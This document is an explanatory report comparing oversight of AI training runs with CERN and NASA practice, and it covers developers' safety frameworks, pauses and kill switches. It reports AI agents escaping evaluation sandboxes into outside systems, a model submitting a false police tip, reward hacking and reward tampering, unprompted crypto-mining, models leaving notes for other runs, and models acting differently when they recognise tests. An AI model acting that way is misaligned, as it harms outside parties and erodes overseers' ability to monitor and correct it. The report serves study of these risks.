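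These measurements showed that the training algorithm computed an unusually large change to the weights before a spike. At about step 56,400, the team lowered the limit on the corrections used to compute these changes. At about step 72,200, it also began to limit the changes themselves whenever they were more than two standard deviations above the recent average. Neither measure stopped the spikes. The team then accidentally switched off the second limit for several thousand steps, which may have made the problem worse. ATLAS's numbered, cross-checked configurations guard against this kind of mistake.

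By step 80,000 the spikes had become unmanageable. The team tried several restarts from that step's checkpoint. In one, it rebuilt the training algorithm's internal record of past changes, which helped for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. In another, it used a different training algorithm, and the loss eventually began to climb.

The team then changed the model's design by adding an operation that keeps certain internal values within a stable range. They loaded the old weights into the new design and raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss rose at first but recovered after about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps. The spikes disappeared, and the team trained for another 80,000 steps with the new design.

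This is better evidence than most accounts of loss spikes provide, because the team tried different remedies from the same checkpoint, but it does not prove that the old design was the only cause. The successful restart also used a fresh warm-up, and the alternative algorithm was poorly tuned. The team had also trained a small model and a trial version with 70 billion weights earlier without the extra step, and neither was seriously unstable.

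Marin published the settings and curves of its failed attempts as well as the successful one. The K2-V2 developers reconstructed a "clean" run from the chain of checkpoints that led to the final model, but they also analysed the branches they had abandoned. The clean run's smooth loss curve alone would not have shown how often they had gone back to an earlier checkpoint.

Marin's loss curves did not show every problem. Near the end of training, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on a set of school mathematics problems. The team found that the training data had accidentally included the test questions in a different format. It discarded 32,000 steps and repeated them with cleaner data, which took as much work as a sixth of the final model's training. Seeing test questions in advance usually raises a score, and the team might not have investigated a good result.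 Physicists use blind analysis to try to avoid this bias toward checking unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones.

### How many people run the training

Automation has made very small crews possible, but the number of people watching a run is a poor measure of how many it needs. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one researcher kept Marin's run going all summer while working mostly on other projects. Google maintained the hardware, which proved very reliable, and students and outside researchers gave advice. Apertus needed engineers from the supercomputing centre and its suppliers as well as the scientists who designed the model.

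Evidence on frontier developers comes mostly from people such as Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and writes Interconnects. Lambert recommends small core teams. He argues that only a few people can make the final choices about a model's design and data, because these choices affect one another. Companies can more easily add staff to collect data or write tests. Lambert warns that large teams become territorial, and that a company will fail if its directors demand results from their own groups before they allow a model to be released. This is an argument against giving every department a veto, but it applies less to a reviewer with no stake in whose work goes into the model.

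Large pretraining runs are rare, so researchers have to finish an improvement before the next one starts or wait for a later run, and each start is a natural time for a review. Work in the later stages of training is almost continuous, so a company would have to choose when to hold reviews.

Developers also experiment on small models before large ones in the later stages of training. For Tülu 3, about 80 percent of the experiments used a model with 8 billion weights, about 19 percent used one with 70 billion, and only a handful used the full 405 billion. According to Lambert, watching the processors is mostly idle time, and preparing data probably takes the longest. The OPT-175B engineers, by contrast, spent large parts of the day in 2021 watching curves and replacing machines.

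### What the logs leave out

The most detailed records come from projects that had already decided to be open. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists public logbooks, including those for Meta's OPT-175B and the models of BigScience, an open research collaboration. The developers of Salamandra noted in 2025 that teams had rarely published complete logbooks. K2-Horizon's developers have since released theirs. Meta's and ByteDance's papers cover larger clusters, but each mainly presents a new recovery system, so the companies had a reason to choose examples in which it did well. Frontier developers may have better tools, or bigger problems, than these sources describe.

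The logs also contain much more about equipment and loss than about the model's behaviour. Meta sorts the interruptions of its 32,000-processor job into 16 causes, including cooling and network cables. Foreman warns that a falling loss does not prove that a model is learning, and recommends regular tests as well. For these tests, Argonne reports scores on four sets of questions about science and everyday reasoning. K2-Horizon's developers tested their models' abilities throughout training but describe the safety check as one of the last steps, after training ended. Frontier developers report tests for dangerous abilities in separate documents.

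ByteDance's list of about 55,000 interruptions has categories for faulty equipment, software errors, slow or stalled jobs, invalid loss values, and changes to code or data. It has no category for runs stopped because of the model's behaviour. Such stops may still have happened, since an engineer who changed the data after seeing worrying behaviour would have recorded the change as an ordinary adjustment.

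## What AI developers' rules and incident reports show

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike ByteDance, described stopping work because of a model's behaviour. In most cases they stopped after models had acted on real computer systems without permission. Their safety frameworks set out the rules they had made for themselves, and their incident reports describe what happened under those rules. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves.

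### Thresholds and the timing of tests

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July names four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches one if it could significantly help people who have basic technical training, and the other if it could replace rare experts for a well-funded team. Another threshold concerns models with enough access, independence and skill at subterfuge to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

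The fourth threshold is the automation of research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happened in one. If the combined effect of more computing and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year.

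Anthropic's policy no longer specifies when to test a checkpoint. From October 2024 until February 2026, it required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because teams were rushing, and admitted that it had finished one round three days late. Even the old rule could leave a whole run untested, because a new model with three times the effective compute of the last one assessed would not have triggered an assessment.

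Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all released models, as well as internally used models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses much greater risks. These duties don't appear to cover a model still in training that nobody uses yet.

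OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, so the Critical requirement applies directly to training.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. The first version, from 2024, set a target of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

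### Who decides and who can object

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

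Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or not, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. At least one executive who can receive reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. According to Anthropic (2026), employees can also make informal inquiries. These channels are for breaches of the rules, whereas NASA's formal dissent process covers any decision. An Anthropic employee who thinks a permitted run is unwise can comment on the draft Risk Report, and the decision-makers receive those comments, but the policy does not guarantee a written answer or an appeal.

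Anthropic has also narrowed its commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has committed to delaying development only for models that cross the automated research threshold, and only if it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections. Anthropic says it remains free to pause at other times.

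Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious argument against promising to stop alone. But the new commitment depends on knowing a lot about competitors, which Anthropic admits it often won't, so the promise may rarely apply, even when the company's own evidence is worrying.

OpenAI has moved towards stricter rules for training. Under its 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as a long-term aim because it doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those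 for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would decide on a training run. After the training team makes its case, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and estimates the risk separately. The training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants to hold the leader of a run accountable in performance reviews.

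If someone is assigned to disagree, criticism does not depend on an employee's courage. Such an assignment might have helped the person who stopped speaking up about Starliner. The reviewers with vetoes are not fully independent, because all those named are executives of the company that wants the model. An objection from one of them would still stop the run, whereas a NASA project manager can sometimes proceed during an appeal.

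According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These reviews are close to NASA's review gates, except that OpenAI staffs them itself.

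### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ calculations in training, which can be well before the run ends. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the act. Signatories must choose trigger points in advance, such as amounts of computing or stages of development, and run simpler tests when they reach them. They may continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. These trigger points resemble hold points, but each company proposes its own, along with its own standard of acceptable risk.

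California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, assess catastrophic risks before they release a model or use it extensively themselves, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. They must also give staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers. But the law does not require tests at any particular point in training, or state approval for a training run.

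OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both sets of rules. It applies to released models and some used only internally. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds for computing power.

| | During training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed test interval; must delay in two competitive situations | Risk Reports cover models that pose much greater risks | Analysis of significantly more capable models |
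| OpenAI | Safeguards at the Critical threshold; safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning | Safety review, alignment tests and monitoring | Safeguards at the High threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests | Safety case for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research | Safety case at critical levels |
| EU code | Tests at trigger points; continue only if the risk is acceptable | Risk must be acceptable | Full assessment and a report to the Commission |
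| California | No specific tests | Risk assessment and regular summaries | Published report |

### Incidents in evaluations and internal use

The largest group of incidents happened while companies were testing models or using them internally. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the restrictions meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

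OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that by September the company had scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner.

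OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, but Anthropic's models faced none, because somebody had left internet access open by mistake. The models had been told they had no access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. It also blames the behaviour of the models, which were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task and seem to have explained away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what they could do, so the results do not show how often a released model would act this way.

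On 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases, from both evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, ran commands on a university's server after its public tool failed, and obtained public data without paying the fee. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction because it couldn't finish the task as given. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

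In one case, the company asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

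The police received the tip on 18 July, and their system marked it as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and published its report 11 days after that. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the case unacceptable. Anthropic wrote that these cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Both judgements are reasonable. The tip wasted little police time, but that depended on the police's spam filter, and Anthropic would have been just as slow to notice a more convincing tip.

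Legal deadlines would not have shortened the 72 days, because they start only when the company knows about the incident. California gives companies 15 days from then to report a critical safety incident, and the EU code gives them between two and 15 days. A false tip probably would not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. The White House has since told AI companies to notify affected parties.

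Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* adds that the company dropped some public evaluations, moved others to offline versions, and restricted how models can use its web-fetching tools. The suspension does not cover ordinary internal use, where at least one of the cases occurred. For that use, Anthropic has to rely on restricted tools and on software that detects and blocks such actions.

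### Incidents during training

An unwanted action during an evaluation usually doesn't change the model. In reinforcement learning, the same action may earn a reward, and the next update then makes it more likely. Incidents during training are therefore a separate problem, and there are fewer public accounts of them.

*Let It Flow*, the technical report on ROME, an AI agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, contains one of the earliest incident reports. During reinforcement learning, a firewall that was part of a general security system raised alarms about traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security fault or an intruder. The alarms returned at irregular times over several runs, and the engineers eventually matched them to actions the model had taken without being asked. They could explain the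 alarms only because they had kept detailed records of what the model did.

OpenAI had a similar incident on 20 September 2026, when a research model in training reached the internet because of a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the model had contacted an outside chatbot.

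OpenAI had also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, which was new to the engineers, because they already knew about the Hugging Face incident when they improved the monitoring. But the September case shows only that the monitoring caught one incident, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many it missed.

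Anthropic's clearest example came in February 2026, during reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview, and involved no outside system. The model began to write notes to a "reviewer", even when the task mentioned no reviewer, and added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. These were signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, discarded three days of training and changed the training environments (the tasks and settings in which the model practises). Engineers also go back to a checkpoint after a loss spike, but here somebody had to recognise the problem from what the model wrote, because a model that is exploiting its reward can look as if it is improving.

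By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real reasons. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month. The teams flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could exploit. Any that needed fixing had to be certified again before they could be used in training.

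Anthropic tested how much such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments with exploitable rewards. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tried to tamper with its own reward. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not behave as badly. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that flawed environments can cause dangerous behaviour, because little else had changed. It does not show that flawed environments caused the summer's incidents, since real training mixes good and bad environments. Anthropic claims only that they probably contributed.

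Anthropic's human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about an environment as false alarms, so it stayed in training longer than it should have. NASA's managers made a similar mistake with damage they had become used to, though Anthropic does not report why its reviewers dismissed the warnings.

### Stopping a run

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to test the safeguards.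 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

It is unclear how much the threshold influenced the pause. If the pause was over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it must have started by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The framework also required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not define "adequate". OpenAI could therefore choose how much to stop and when to start again. At CERN, by contrast, experts agree on the checklist before the beam goes in, though they can still disagree about whether an item is complete.

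After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October, without a connection to the live internet.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and some cybersecurity evaluations for several weeks over the summer. Some of the environments were still paused at the end of August, awaiting manual review or better monitoring. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that both companies have slowed some of their work but neither is stopping.

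Stopping a single job is now largely automatic at OpenAI. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system announced in November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent has its own identification number and must be linked to an approved safety case. Before the model produces any output, the software checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a researcher or a monitoring program cancels the job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests, so the models stop rather than run unsupervised.

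OpenAI put the stop in the shared software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs. The stop works like an interlock, but it cannot undo what a model has already done, and the rest of the job may keep running.

Detection and human judgement can take much longer than the 35-second shutdown. In the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the activity, so the whole process could take an hour. The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

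The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, unlike the discussions before Challenger's last flight. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it requires takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use being monitored.

### The research exemption

Euronews reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

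Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing, because the act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. An unreleased model in an internal evaluation seems to fit this description. If they are right, the law would have the least control over models when they may have the fewest safeguards.

One objection is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although the act defines such testing as a planned trial, so an accidental connection to the internet may not count. Another is that companies must manage the risks of the most capable models throughout their life cycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the main pretraining run. The exemption is also much harder to apply to Claude Haiku 4.5, which was on sale long before it sent the false tip. The argument is therefore strongest for incidents during training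 and weakest for internal use of released models.

### What outsiders can check

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The two pauses and the delay to its largest run support the company's reply. But the September incident happened after the first round of improvements, and OpenAI paused the second time in response to it.

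Pauses are also weak evidence about culture, which is mostly how a team acts when it is behind schedule and nothing has gone wrong yet. Robinson was well placed to see this, but one departing employee's view can be unrepresentative. Interviews with many employees, like those in the Starliner investigation, would test culture much better than either statement.

According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or data on how often it stops jobs and how many of those stops are false alarms. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell whether a month with no reported problems really had none or the monitors missed them. They also cannot see whether a senior reviewer has ever used the veto, or how demanding the approved safety cases are.

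Anthropic plans to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently review its summer incidents. Under its policy, Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year. This review checks whether the company followed its own procedures but does not assess whether the resulting decisions were sound. A Risk Report must receive a full outside review only if it covers a model above the automated research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

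The number of incidents a company finds depends on what it looks for. A month after publishing the results of its large scan, Anthropic reported several other kinds of unintended action.

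## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Some people who compare AI development with CERN want to copy how physicists run a large project. Others want to copy CERN's structure as an organisation that many countries jointly own and fund. It helps to keep the two ideas separate, because a company could adopt CERN's checklists without a treaty, and an international laboratory could still run its training badly.

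### Hoecker's advice to model builders

In the February 2026 talk to builders of open language models, former ATLAS spokesperson Andreas Hoecker advised them to plan the move from research to production early, because innovation needs freedom but "large-scale delivery needs discipline". Hoecker also said that, before members start arguing for their own options, a project should announce how, when and on what criteria it will make a major technical choice. It should prefer a robust solution that arrives on time to a perfect one that arrives too late.

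Late design changes also disrupted the Apertus schedule. A poorly explained choice can provoke a revolt, as happened with ATLAS's muon detector.

Hoecker, however, is mainly concerned with delivering a working detector on time and within budget. Physicists rarely have to ask whether the finished instrument will do something harmful on its own, and people can use a call for pragmatism to justify a shorter safety test as easily as a simpler design. The warning that reviews too rarely stop projects is more useful for safety, and it is fairly credible because a former leader of such a project has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. But the talk gives no figures for how many projects reviewers should have stopped.

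### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers very different plans. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts that people have given this name. It proposes using Porter's five forces to compare them. This is a business strategy method for assessing the pressure on a firm from rivals, newcomers, substitutes, suppliers and customers.

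European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that the EU wanted to replicate CERN's success. CERN concentrates on fundamental research at one site, while the EU's version would also develop technology and would be a network of hubs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, wants such a body to pursue several approaches to trustworthy AI at once, with €30–35 billion over three years for computing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites both CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for a partnership between countries. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* draws lessons from CERN for an international body that would study the risks of AI.

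Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, suggests merging the leading AI efforts into a single civilian project. Its members would first design very secure chips and data centres, because thieves could otherwise take whatever the project produced. They would then work on safety, agree on a plan for building much more capable AI, carry it out, and distribute the benefits around the world. Brundage expects the steps to overlap in practice and is not sure that the proposal is right overall.

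These proposals mostly concern who should own, fund and govern AI development. CERN's history shows that those choices do not determine how safely people run the equipment. The LHC has had few serious failures since its 2008 accident, though its international structure is the same. CERN fixed the weaknesses with better equipment, without a new treaty.

Some practices depend on the institution. Physicists at CERN review the work of colleagues who work for other employers, and they expect to need one another for decades. Reviewers inside a company work for the same employer as the training team and often own shares in the company. Brundage's plan deals with this partly through operating rules, such as clear limits on who may change a model's behaviour, regular attacks by outside testers and thorough investigations of incidents. A single company could adopt all of these rules now, though outsiders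 would have less reason to trust it.

### Beam energy and computing power

Before the LHC's crew adds more bunches of protons, experts can calculate how much energy the beam will store, and tests on metal plates have shown how many protons it takes to damage them. AI developers can predict fairly well how the loss will fall as they use more computing power, but they have no comparable way to estimate how much harm a model with a lower loss could do. Doubling the computing power might add little danger, or it might be enough for the model to learn to break out of its sandbox.

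OpenAI has suggested a common scale. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of ability. They would define the levels mainly by perplexity, together with other tests. If a model's average loss per token is *L*, its perplexity is *e*ᴸ. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. Reducing the loss from 2.08 to 1.95 lowers the perplexity from 8 to 7.

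Such a scale would let a developer plan steps in advance, as CERN does with the number of bunches. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness because much of that improvement comes from the reinforcement learning stage, when models also practise with tools. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values, because the company calculated them with internal code.

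The lack of a theory matters less if the steps are mainly for finding faults. In 2022, CERN's experts found faults at every intensity step, many of them unrelated to the beam's energy. AI engineers could also stop at regular intervals to inspect the model, the training data and the logs. They couldn't calculate how large the next step may safely be, so they would have to choose its size by judgement and take smaller steps after a surprise.

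It may be better to increase a model's access in steps than its computing power. The same model can do far more damage with passwords and a live internet connection than in a closed sandbox, and engineers can control access directly. They could begin without tools, then add tools in a sandbox, a stored copy of part of the web, a few live sites and finally the open internet. OpenAI already designs its networks so that breaking one barrier should not be enough to reach the internet. But a model that is good at hacking may give itself more access, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. Engineers therefore need to measure how well a model can hack before they rely on the sandbox.

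### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a superconducting magnet, a language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which could make the results misleading. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research organisation, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

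Anthropic's own figure for the same model is much lower. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found strong signs of test recognition in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. UK AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity and counted only cases in which treating the situation as a test seemed to influence a specific choice.

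cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for it.

A model can behave worse in tests than in real use, though the more obvious worry is the reverse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of the test cases and in 5 to 24 percent of the real ones.

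The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised that it was a test. When they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, they did so 61 percent of the time. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they did so only 23 percent of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The study does not prove that the wrong guess caused the failure, since confusing tasks could lead to both. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones.

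Bad behaviour in a test is still useful evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in UK AISI's own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they relied on. When the researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model says it is in a simulation.

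A failed test can therefore justify stopping a run, but a passed test is weak support for giving the model more freedom. Developers can also use evidence from the run itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that the company tracks signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change the training. This monitoring covers far more of the model's behaviour than a short test does, though the model may think the training tasks are tests too.

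OpenAI has also proposed tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a limit above which a run may not go ahead, according to The Indian Express. This would stop a developer from relying on a test that no longer works. But if engineers trained the model to meet the limit, it might only learn to stop mentioning that it suspects a test.

Monitoring AI models is also getting harder. Companies often use one model to review another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. CERN's experts can usually assume that an instrument that worked last year measures the same thing this year, but AI developers have to test their monitoring again for each new model.

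### What a stop leaves behind

When the LHC's protection system dumps the beam, the beam's stored energy is gone within a fraction of a second. But stopping a training run leaves the latest checkpoint on a disk. Someone with access could copy it, resume training or use the model for something else, so stopping the run removes only part of the danger.

Weights do nothing unless somebody runs them on a computer, so a developer can reduce this danger by guarding them. Brundage wants enough security that nobody could remove weights from a data centre without a highly visible series of decisions by many people. A company could apply the same rule to checkpoints from a stopped run and require a second signature before anyone loads one. For ordinary security of this kind, a weapons store or a bank vault is a better model than an accelerator.

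The saved weights also give AI developers an advantage over NASA, which cannot bring Europa Clipper back to the workshop. Developers can return to an earlier checkpoint and train differently from there. When Anthropic found that a model had learned to exploit a reward, for example, it lost only three days of training.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint brings back the old weights but does not undo what the model did in the meantime. If it sent the police a false tip, the tip stays in their system. The model may also have written training material for other models or graded their work, and those models would keep what they learned from it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI therefore wants to be able to trace every such use of a model later found to be faulty.

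A training run can leave traces even inside a company. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI models in training used an internal file store to leave notes for models in other runs, which used the information to improve their answers. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would not have deleted those notes, so engineers would also have had to clear the file store and check which other runs had read from it.

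Training is easier to reverse than a launch as long as the model has no contact with anything outside the run. Pretraining mostly meets this condition. Reinforcement learning with tools meets it only if the sandbox isolates the model and engineers keep complete records.

### Rivalry and secrecy

ATLAS and CMS compete for discoveries, but they share an accelerator, publish their results and have no customers to lose. AI companies sell similar products and keep their methods secret. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

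Competition discourages long pauses in particular. A shift handover or a second signature takes minutes and reveals nothing to a rival. Numbered settings like those at ATLAS may save time, because engineers can see at once what has changed. Space missions can face commercial pressure too, as Starliner did.

Secrecy causes more trouble if the purpose is to give outsiders a reason to trust the company. Hoecker advises projects to work openly by default, which suits builders of open models but not companies whose methods are their main asset. One compromise is to let a few outsiders in under agreed conditions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week trial in which the group's staff work on site at OpenAI, assess its internal alignment tests and report to the public as well as to the company. The trial covers the quality of those tests, not the decision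 to continue a particular run. It also needed OpenAI's consent, whereas a NASA project can't refuse a Standing Review Board.

A merged project like the one Brundage proposes would reduce the pressure by giving one careful group a large lead. But it would also remove the competitors who might notice its mistakes. CERN has two general-purpose detectors so that each team can check the other's discoveries.

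### A few months between models

ATLAS took 16 years from its letter of intent to the start of the collider, and the same detector then recorded collisions for many years. Frontier developers can replace a model within months, so their staff have less time to learn how a system behaves, and their tests quickly become outdated. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that a scenario that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

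Short cycles also give people more practice. A developer with three large runs a year and six hold points in each would complete 18 checks, about as many as the 17 checklists that CERN's experts completed in 2023. NASA's project teams go through most of their review gates only once. An AI company could therefore learn fairly soon which checklist items catch faults and which waste time, if it keeps the results and records the faults that every check missed.

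How much an AI lab could learn from earlier training runs depends on how similar the runs are. CERN, for example, returned to smaller steps when it changed the spacing of the particle bunches. A sensible rule for AI would be to shorten the checks only after several similar runs, and to restore the full checks after a major change in the model's design, training tasks or tools.

### What counts as the launch

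A space mission has one obvious point of no return, the launch. For AI developers, several events could count as that point, and they differ in what the developer can still undo afterward.

| Event | What changes | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
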